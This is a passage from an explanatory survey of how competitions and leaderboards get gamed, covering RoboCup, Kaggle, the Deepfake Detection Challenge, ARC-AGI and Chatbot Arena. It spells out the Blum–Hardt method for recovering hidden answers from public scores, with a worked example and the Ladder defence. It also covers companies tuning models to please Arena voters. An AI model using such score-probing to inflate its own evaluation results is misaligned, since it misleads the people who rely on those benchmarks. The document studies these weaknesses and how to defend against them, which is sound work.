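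The judges were not very consistent. They came from the competing teams, often had little time to learn the criteria, and in 2014 rarely gave the written reasons called for in the rules. The marking scheme also discouraged some teams from playing in goal in 2014, because they thought goalkeepers had fewer chances to earn marks. After the 2015 scheme added a separate mark for positioning, more robots played in goal.

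Drop-in rankings matched main-competition rankings only loosely. Genter and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 in 2013 (when only six teams took part), 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. The Australian team rUNSWift won the main competition in both 2014 and 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in contest both times. Its low rankings came from the results of the mixed teams it played in. The judges gave its robot the second-highest mark in 2014 and the fifth-highest in 2015, so it was not necessarily a bad teammate.

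After each of these contests, the top five drop-in robots formed an "All Star" side and played the main champion. They lost 4–2 to rUNSWift in 2014, a respectable score against a team that had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several robots often went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that programmers may have designed the robots not to rely on teammates, and that the robots could not adjust when their teammates were good. If so, even this contest had produced a somewhat narrow strategy, suited to playing with weak and unreliable partners. The fifth-placed robot in 2015 had ignored all messages from its teammates and just found the ball and kicked it.

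### RoboCup in 2026

The Standard Platform League and the Humanoid League became a single Humanoid Soccer League in 2026. In RoboCup Federation's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026), the organisers set out three divisions:

| Division | Maximum height | Maximum weight | Robots per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 110 cm | 15 kg | Up to 4 or 7 |
| Middle | 125 cm | 25 kg | Up to 3 or 5 |
| Large | 190 cm | 80 kg | Up to 3 or 5 |

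Teams may use commercial robots or build their own. If either team chooses the smaller line-up, the lower limit on player numbers applies, so programs must cope with different team sizes. UT Austin (2026) reports that its robots repeatedly tried to pass from indirect free kicks when they had no teammates on the pitch. The team still came fourth of 22 in the Large Division, and it concluded that more testing in simulation would have saved time at the event.

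The merger also relaxed at least one restriction. The Standard Platform League had allowed each team only 1,200 messages a game, about one a second, and planned to lower the limit so that robots would send messages only when they had something useful to report. B-Human, the team from Bremen, says it switched to sending messages at regular intervals because the new league allows more of them.

B-Human, a twelve-time champion, won the Middle Division on a robot platform that DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) describes as new. The team won all eight games, with a combined score of 73–3. This is good evidence that its success did not depend on the Nao, although its programmers had time to prepare for the change.

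The 3D simulation league changed just as much. It moved to a new simulator with two new robot models, and teams of seven play on a 55 by 36 metre pitch. The goal is now 27.5 metres from the centre spot, beyond the range of UT Austin Villa's 2014 kick. Teams play several round robins, then semi-finals and a final. The 2D league still has eleven players a side, plus a coach program.

### The cost of changing the rules

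Frequent rule changes make it hard to compare one year with another. If teams score fewer goals, the defenders may have improved, or the pitch may be larger. StarCraft organisers could measure progress by entering old bots in new tournaments. The 3D league also publishes its entrants' programs, but the older ones control a simulated Nao, which is not one of the two models allowed in 2026.

The new Humanoid Soccer League had no earlier results with which to seed its teams, so the organisers chose a Swiss system, with four or five rounds to seed the knockout stage, according to RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026). The top seed won in the Middle and Large divisions. In the Small Division, the top seed, CAU Mountain&Sea, won all five Swiss games, including a 5–2 win over Hamburg Bit-Bots and a 7–1 win over GeoHBots, but then lost 3–0 to Hamburg in the semi-final and 6–5 to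 GeoHBots in the match for third place. There were too few games to tell whether the seeding or the knockout was closer to the teams' true order.

The easiest way to answer such questions at RoboCup is to replay a simulation tournament thousands of times, but the main competition will soon drop the simulation leagues. The RoboCup Federation announced in *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (2025) that 2027 will be the last international competition for the small-size, middle-size and soccer simulation leagues, as it concentrates on humanoid robots. Regional events may keep the simulation leagues going.

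## Kaggle prediction contests

In most contests on Kaggle, which has run competitions since 2010, entrants all try to predict the same hidden answers and do not play each other. (Game Arena is an exception.) Adding weak entrants therefore cannot change the order of the others, although it can when StarCraft bots or soccer robots play each other. A narrow strategy can still win a prediction contest, but it has to exploit the test instead of the opponents.

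In a typical contest, the organisers publish a set of examples with the correct answers and a test set without them. Entrants train a model on the first set and send in predictions for the test set. Kaggle immediately scores the predictions on part of the test set and shows the result on a *public leaderboard*. After the deadline, it ranks everyone by their scores on the rest, on the *private leaderboard*. The Photo Quality Prediction contest, for example, used 3,600 of its 12,000 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. In some contests, entrants send in a program instead, and Kaggle runs it on data they never see.

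According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the private leaderboard is meant to limit *overfitting*. A model overfits when it matches particular examples so closely that it does worse on others. Entrants can cause this by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that raise their public score, because some of those gains are due to luck.

### Recovering the answers from the scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a public score without a model. The entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that get at least half the answers right, and then submits the majority vote of those.

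Suppose the public part has eight yes-or-no answers, which are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. The entrant makes five random submissions:

| Submission | Guesses | Correct | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 | No |
| E | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 | No |
| Majority of A, B and C | 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 7 | – |

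The vote gets seven of the eight answers right, although the entrant has seen only scores. A, B and C are each right slightly more often than chance, and they are mostly wrong on different answers, so when one is wrong, the other two usually outvote it. Seven is a lucky result, since three random submissions with five correct answers each would typically produce a vote with five or six.

The attack also works on a realistic scale. With 4,000 public answers, 500 random submissions should be enough for a public score of about 58%, and 1,000 for about 61%. The same vote would still score about 50% on the private answers, because the public scores contained no information about them. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public answers. The entrant does not need to know which items are public.

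This attack cannot win a contest, because the private part decides the final ranking, but it can still do harm. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that a false lead may discourage others from making a final submission, and that an entrant can use recovered answers as extra training data.

### How the Ladder limits the leak

Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit and rounds the scores it shows. Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm, the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

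In the example above, with a margin of one answer, the entrant would see a score of 5 after submission A and again after B, C, D and E, and so could not tell which of the later submissions to keep. A vote of all five submissions gets five answers right, no better than A alone.

Organisers may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates one. It compares the new submission with the previous best, answer by answer, and requires a larger improvement than chance would typically produce.

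Each time a random submission beats the previous best, the next one is less likely to, so the number of new best scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard by ten. Blum and Hardt's upper limit on the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set, so it rises by only about a quarter over the same range.

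The Ladder is less effective if one person has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of public answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports another weakness in the Ladder, which leads to severe overfitting when the public part is small.

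### How much entrants overfit in practice

Roelofs and colleagues examined about 120 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little overfitting to the public score. Blum and Hardt also found little in the Photo Quality contest. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When they recalculated both leaderboards with the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed.

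These findings are consistent with the attack, which shows what a determined entrant could do with hundreds of submissions. The 200 teams in the Photo Quality contest made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each. Most entrants also submit real models, which learn mainly from the training data. Blum and Hardt note that people who use the leaderboard only to check for clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

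Some entrants do overfit, however. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests and compares their scores with the private leaderboards because some human submissions had overfitted to the public ones.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, in which Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but fell to eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Its public score peaked sharply at certain settings but its private score did not, so the private leaderboard worked as intended.

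A private leaderboard usually tests only new examples of the same kind as the public one, since organisers tend to split one collection of data at random. Suppose every fake video in a collection is slightly blurred. A detector that only looks for blur will get similarly high scores on the public and private data, but it will miss fakes that are sharp. Little overfitting to the public score is therefore good evidence that the ranking is not mostly luck, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the winner is brittle.

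### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran a contest in 2019 and 2020 that did change the kind of data. Entrants had to detect *deepfakes*, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. The contest attracted more than 2,000 participants and offered $1 million in prizes.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers filmed 3,426 paid actors and made more than 100,000 fake clips with eight methods, although most came from one popular method. They put different actors in the training and test sets so that a detector could not succeed by recognising faces. The public test set had 4,000 videos, and the private one had 10,000, including real deepfakes from outside the collection.

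In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best accuracy on the public data was 82.56%, according to VentureBeat. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, reached 65.18% on the private data. According to the challenge's website, Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the models that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

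The two accuracy figures probably belong to different models, so no single detector may have lost 17 percentage points. Some overfitting is also likely, since participants submitted over 35,000 models. But that averages only about 17 per participant, and choosing the luckiest of 17 similar models on 4,000 videos would normally add a point or two to measured accuracy, so the new videos probably explain most of the drop.

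A harder test would lower even a robust detector's score, so the change in ranking is better evidence than the drop in scores that some detectors depended more than others on the familiar data. However, entries with almost equal scores can swap places by chance.

Fortune (2020) quotes Facebook as saying that detecting fakes made with unseen techniques was "still a hard and open research problem". Dolhansky and colleagues are more positive, and conclude that a detector trained only on the contest's data can generalise to real deepfakes. Both statements are reasonable, since an accuracy of 65% is better than guessing, but the public leaderboard had made the detectors look much better than they were.

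### ARC and brute-force search

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 in an attempt to test general ability with tasks that nobody could prepare for. It later became ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence". Each task has a different rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which that rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

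Kaggle hosted the first ARC contest in 2020, with 913 teams. The organisers' paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the winner used brute-force search over hand-written operations. This kind of program tries combinations of operations, such as cropping a grid and then reflecting it, until one produces the right output for every example, and then applies that combination to the new grid. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks, while no entry based on deep learning solved more than 1%.

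Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, re-examined the 2020 entries. Together, the teams had solved 49% of the private tasks, all with some form of brute-force search, although the best single entry had solved only about 20%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that many of the tasks were too easy to solve by brute force and were poor measures of progress towards general intelligence.

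They also say that combining the 2020 entries could technically have scored 49%. That seems a little generous, because a combined program would have had to choose two answers per task without knowing which entry was right. But a program using brute-force search did reach 40% in 2024, so their main point holds. The contest was meant to measure general ability, but it rewarded a method that relied on operations people had written specifically for coloured grids.

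### Training for a test of novelty

The ARC Prize, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in 2024, offered $600,000 for a score of 85%, but nobody reached it. The best results came from *test-time training*, in which a language model gets a short round of extra training on the examples in each task before it answers. Without this step, no model that predicted the output grid directly scored above 11%.

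Entrants also trained their models beforehand on large collections of similar puzzles, one of which had 400,000. Each private task still had a new rule, but programmers could train a model on the general type of puzzle as much as they liked.

The MindsAI team had the top score in the 2024 ARC Prize, 55.5%, but was ineligible to win because it chose not to publish its code. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The requirement to publish code encouraged methods that other people could check and reuse.

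The organisers ran a second leaderboard for systems that needed internet access. They compared each system's scores on published and unreleased tasks, and treated a gap of more than 10 percentage points as overfitting. An entry by Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% on the published tasks and 47.5% on the unreleased ones. But the organisers suspected that the sets of tasks differed in difficulty, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

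The main contest had a weakness similar to the one Blum and Hardt described. All four contests up to 2024 had used the same 100 private tasks for both interim and final scores. By then entrants had received about 10,000 scores, each of which could reveal a little about the private tasks.

In 2025 the organisers replaced the tasks with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 hidden tasks for interim scores and another 120 for the final ranking. Scores fell sharply. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team, scored 24.03%. Ordinary people could still solve the new tasks, since at least two untrained testers solved each one.

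The Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network with 7 million parameters (adjustable values), scored 45% on the original ARC tasks but 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Brute-force search also seems to have become less effective. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a 2026 program that searches for solutions without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the published ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 40% for the best search program on the original private tasks. The comparison is rough because the programs and task sets differ.

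Separating interim scores from final ones did not prevent another kind of overfitting. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can overfit without memorising any private task if the public and private tasks are similar enough. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the organisers noticed that it correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, even though their instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They took this as strong evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC material, but they could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

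### ARC Prize in 2026

The 2026 contest kept ARC-AGI-2 and added ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. A program has to work out the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize's rules require entries to run without internet access, which excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Entrants must also publish their code before they receive an official private score.

The organisers announced the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 prize for a perfect score remains unclaimed.

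ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for less than two years. Because its test tasks are private, the winning systems cannot simply memorise answers and must work out rules they have not seen before. But the contest scores them on only one type of puzzle, so it does not measure how well they would do on another. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That score would have won easily in 2025, but a model that small is unlikely to be good at much else.

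General-purpose models have also improved quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the organisers' standard test with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on it, and 100% with software that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. These systems had far more computing power than the contest allows, so their scores cannot be fairly compared with Tufa Labs' result, but they show that a high score no longer requires a system built specially for ARC.

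The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Like RoboCup's organisers, they respond to successful entries by changing the test.

### Combined models and tiny margins

Many successful entries are *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of several models. Majority voting, which improved random guesses, works much better with real models. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because models tend to fail on the same items. Blum and Hardt found such shared errors among the best entries in the Photo Quality contest.

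Ensembles helped a lot in ARC because different methods solved different tasks. In 2024, the best entries that wrote a program for each task and the best that predicted the output directly each scored around 40%, and the top scores came from combining the two approaches. Case and Danger added their search program to NVARC's 2025 system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. *Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* (2020) describes how an entry in the deepfake contest combined four networks and reached the top 3% of the public leaderboard.

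A leaderboard rewards any improvement, however small. Blum and Hardt compared the first entry on the Photo Quality contest's public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using the private data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth entries were clearly different from the first. In the Higgs contest, the winner's lead was solid, but second and third place could easily have been reversed. An entrant can therefore gain several places by adding models whose benefit would be too small to notice in normal use.

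Entrants also face no ranking penalty for using a larger ensemble unless the rules limit computing power. ARC Prize limits entrants to 12 hours on four graphics processors for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and NVARC's system cost about 20 cents per task. Outside the contest, Chollet and colleagues tested software by the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines Gemini 3 Pro's answers. It raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

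The limit still allows complicated entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs, and another revises their answers. They all run on a 176-billion-parameter language model that had to be compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

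Parts of winning entries have often been more useful afterwards than the complete systems. The Higgs contest helped popularise XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost became one of the main tools on Kaggle. NVARC built its 2025 entry on the ARChitects' system from the year before. After the deepfake contest, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said the company would use the findings to improve its existing detector, a more modest plan than adopting the winning model.

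## Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote, whereas Kaggle scores entries against hidden answers. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and later changed its name to LMArena and then, in early 2026, to Arena.

A visitor types any request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count towards the ranking. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Game Arena also uses for chess, so a 100-point lead again means an expected score of 64%.

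Visitors to Chatbot Arena supply the prompts, and companies and researchers supply most of the models. LMSYS (2024), which first ran the site, argued that a constant stream of new prompts would prevent models from learning the test in advance, as they can with a fixed set of questions. The ranking soon became influential. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that investors were using it to judge billions of dollars of spending.

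However, the visitors are not a random sample of the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that software developers are overrepresented among them and that the visitors like puzzles. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A rating therefore measures how much these visitors like a model's replies to the questions they happen to ask.

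### Testing in private

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. The operators report the scores to the company privately, and the company decides which model to release. By April 2025 LMArena had run more than 300 of these tests.

Singh and colleagues studied the effects on the ranking using records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. The public records leave out private tests, so the team also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

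Several members of the team worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Working at Cohere gave them an interest in the outcome, but also access to data that outsiders did not have.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" described private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

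The reply is convincing on whether providers could test unreleased models, but less convincing on how many they could test. In the same document, the operators promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple variants. Even when every provider is allowed to do this, the rule favours companies that know about it. Singh and colleagues had learned of the practice only by asking in November 2024, and they found no private models from academic laboratories.

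### The best of 27 scores

Private testing can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good. If a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, their ratings will differ by chance, and the highest will be on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. If the company publishes only that rating, the model looks better than it is.

The size of the gain depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the win rate over n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each rating point changes the expected score by about 0.00144. The standard error of the rating is therefore

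0.5 / (0.00144 × √n) ≈ 347/√n points

or about 11 points after 1,000 votes. This ignores ties and assumes that the opponents' ratings are already known. The expected gain from luck alone, in rating points, is then:

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

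A gain of 22 points raises a model's expected score against a previously equal opponent only from 50% to 53%. But the leading models were so close on 22 November 2026 that another 22 points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to second.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise.

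The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

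Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the variants. Noise of 11 points would account for a sixth of that variance, so about 8 of the 50 points would be luck, and the other 42 would come from choosing a variant that voters actually preferred.

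Distinct variants of a model do seem to score differently. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap about twice its standard error, and nine other models ranked between them.

Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a reasonable defence of the 42 points, although a company that can test 20 variants still has an advantage over one that tests a single model. It doesn't justify the 8 points of luck, but those are easy to remove. If a variant gets 22 lucky points from its first 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, the expected error in its combined rating falls to about 7 points. Ranking it on the new votes alone would remove that expected error, much as Kaggle's private leaderboard does.

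### Training on the voters' prompts

If a company trains a model to please Chatbot Arena's voters, the model's high rating may accurately reflect their preferences even if the model is no better at anything else, and collecting more votes won't correct this. Access to the site's data makes such training easier.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

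Arena replied that it deliberately showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. It also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models, putting it at 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because Arena's includes models with downloadable parameters but private training data. Adding the paper's two groups of open models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The prompts are more useful to companies because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Over several months, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates.

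To measure the value of the data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. The training runs were the same length and differed only in how much of the material came from the arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

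| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On the Elo scale, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 points, far more than a company could expect to gain by luck from testing 27 variants. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to the arena and did not carry over to other abilities.

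Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as judge, so the result provides no evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's own. But that correlation was measured across ordinary models and may not hold for one trained specifically on arena-style prompts. The experiment shows that arena data helps on them, but the gain in real votes could be much smaller.

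MMLU is also a limited check on what else the model learned, because a short round of training on conversations from any source is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry or law. The flat scores show that the improvement did not extend to exam knowledge, but the model may still have improved at writing or following instructions, which many users would value.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced by Willison, said an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had a rating of 1,417 on LMArena. The version people could download was a different model.

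LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and adding the downloadable version to the site. On 12 April the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, well behind the leading models, according to The Decoder (2025), which also warned that score differences were often marginal. By November 2026 it had fallen to 260th, a few places below Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model.

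LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules at the time did not specifically forbid entering such a model, and that its listed name included the word "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

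Some of the experimental version's rating may have been luck, since Meta had tested 27 variants. The larger problem was that voters had judged a different model from the one Meta released to the public, so even an accurate rating would have been a poor guide to the public model.

### Adjusting for style

The operators had started to correct for some of the voters' tastes before Llama 4. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) examined why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. It concluded that voters partly rewarded long replies and Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

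*Style control* estimates this effect and removes it from the ratings. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from the difference in strength between the two models. Style control adds the difference in style:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + g × style difference

where g measures how much voters respond to the feature. For length, the style difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

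rescaled so that the effects of different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Replies of 500 and 520 words differ by only 0.02, but replies of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 words in both cases. (The operators count tokens, the pieces of text that models process, rather than words.)

LMSYS estimates the strengths and g together from all the votes. It found that g was 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling sets the standard deviation of each feature to 1, a reply one standard deviation longer gets an advantage of about 43 rating points, enough to beat an equally good reply 56% of the time.

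Several models changed places:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor, which was true on average, but formatting mattered more for some models. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while adjusting for length alone moved it up only two.

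The adjustment can also overcorrect. A longer reply may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the method cannot fully separate useful detail from padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised experiments. But the changes in rank are good evidence that the original ranking rewarded presentation, especially since two of the models that fell furthest were small.

Style control covers only the features its operators choose to measure, so a developer can look for other features that voters like. In April 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the analysis, using a language model to classify the tone of each reply. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though they may also have been better in other ways. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the models to insult them. After Arena adjusted for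 emojis and tone, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the new search leaderboard would use the ordinary method instead of style control. The operators had found that style affected votes differently there. The announcement suggests that style control was by then the default on the main text leaderboard.

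### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations: publish the score of every variant, limit the number of private variants, choose models for battles more fairly, retire open and closed models at equal rates, and announce each retirement. The operators adopted some of these ideas but rejected the first two.

Arena's April 2026 policy still allows a company to test and withdraw private variants, with no fixed limit on their number. Only the company sees the scores of variants it does not release, so it can still choose the best of many results.

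The operators dealt with the luck in those results by marking scores as "preliminary". Since September 2025, a model that was tested privately keeps this label after release until it has enough new votes. The operators originally planned to require 2,000 new votes if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, but the 2026 policy gives no number. The label only warns readers about the inflated score, which new votes then gradually lower.

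The policy also addresses what happened with Llama 4. If a company wants its model listed shortly before release, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This prevents companies from advertising one model's rating and releasing another, but they can still release a model trained to please voters.

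Chatbot Arena now makes model retirements public. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had only 47. They worried that old results would become misleading as prompts changed. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through a shift from the first task to the second changed the rank of all four. They made up the win rates, so the simulation does not measure the size of the error on the real site.

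The operators also give less weight to battles involving models that appear often, and they improved the method for doing this in July 2025. The weighting is meant to stop the choice of pairings from biasing the ratings, but it does not change how much data each company receives. In the same month, they strengthened two filters. One limits repeated prompts and removes about 10% of votes, and the other discards conversations in which a visitor tries to find out a model's identity.

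New ways of collecting votes can introduce new biases. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through. The operators found that voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left, as well as models made by the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. They now correct for both effects the same way they correct for style.

### Arena in late 2026

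By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the top ten were within 26 points of one another, so the first would beat the tenth only about 54% of the time. Arena also has separate rankings for categories such as web development, search, documents, images, video and AI agents.

Some newer rankings use only part of the text data. One, introduced in November 2025, counts only prompts at the highest level of expertise, about 5.5% of the total, and eight others cover occupational fields such as law and medicine. These help readers who care about a particular kind of work, because popular replies to casual questions can no longer make up for a model's weak answers in that field. However, the people who wrote the prompts still judge the answers, and they may not notice a mistake in one that is confidently worded.

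Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June. Its customers include AI companies, so some of the companies Arena ranks also pay it to help them improve their models.

Arena now describes its text leaderboard more narrowly, as a ranking of which model is "the best at everyday chat." The results fit that description well. Claude Fable 5.2 leads ARC Prize's standard test on ARC-AGI-3 but is eighth in Arena's text ranking with 1,502 points, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February.

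## Leaderboards for AI agents

Leaderboards for AI agents test whether a system completes a task, usually by having a program check the result, whereas Arena's voters judge whether they like a reply. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites, running code or looking up a customer's booking. It needs a *scaffold*, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns the model's text into actions. Each entrant is therefore a model plus a scaffold, although people often read the result as a score for the model alone.

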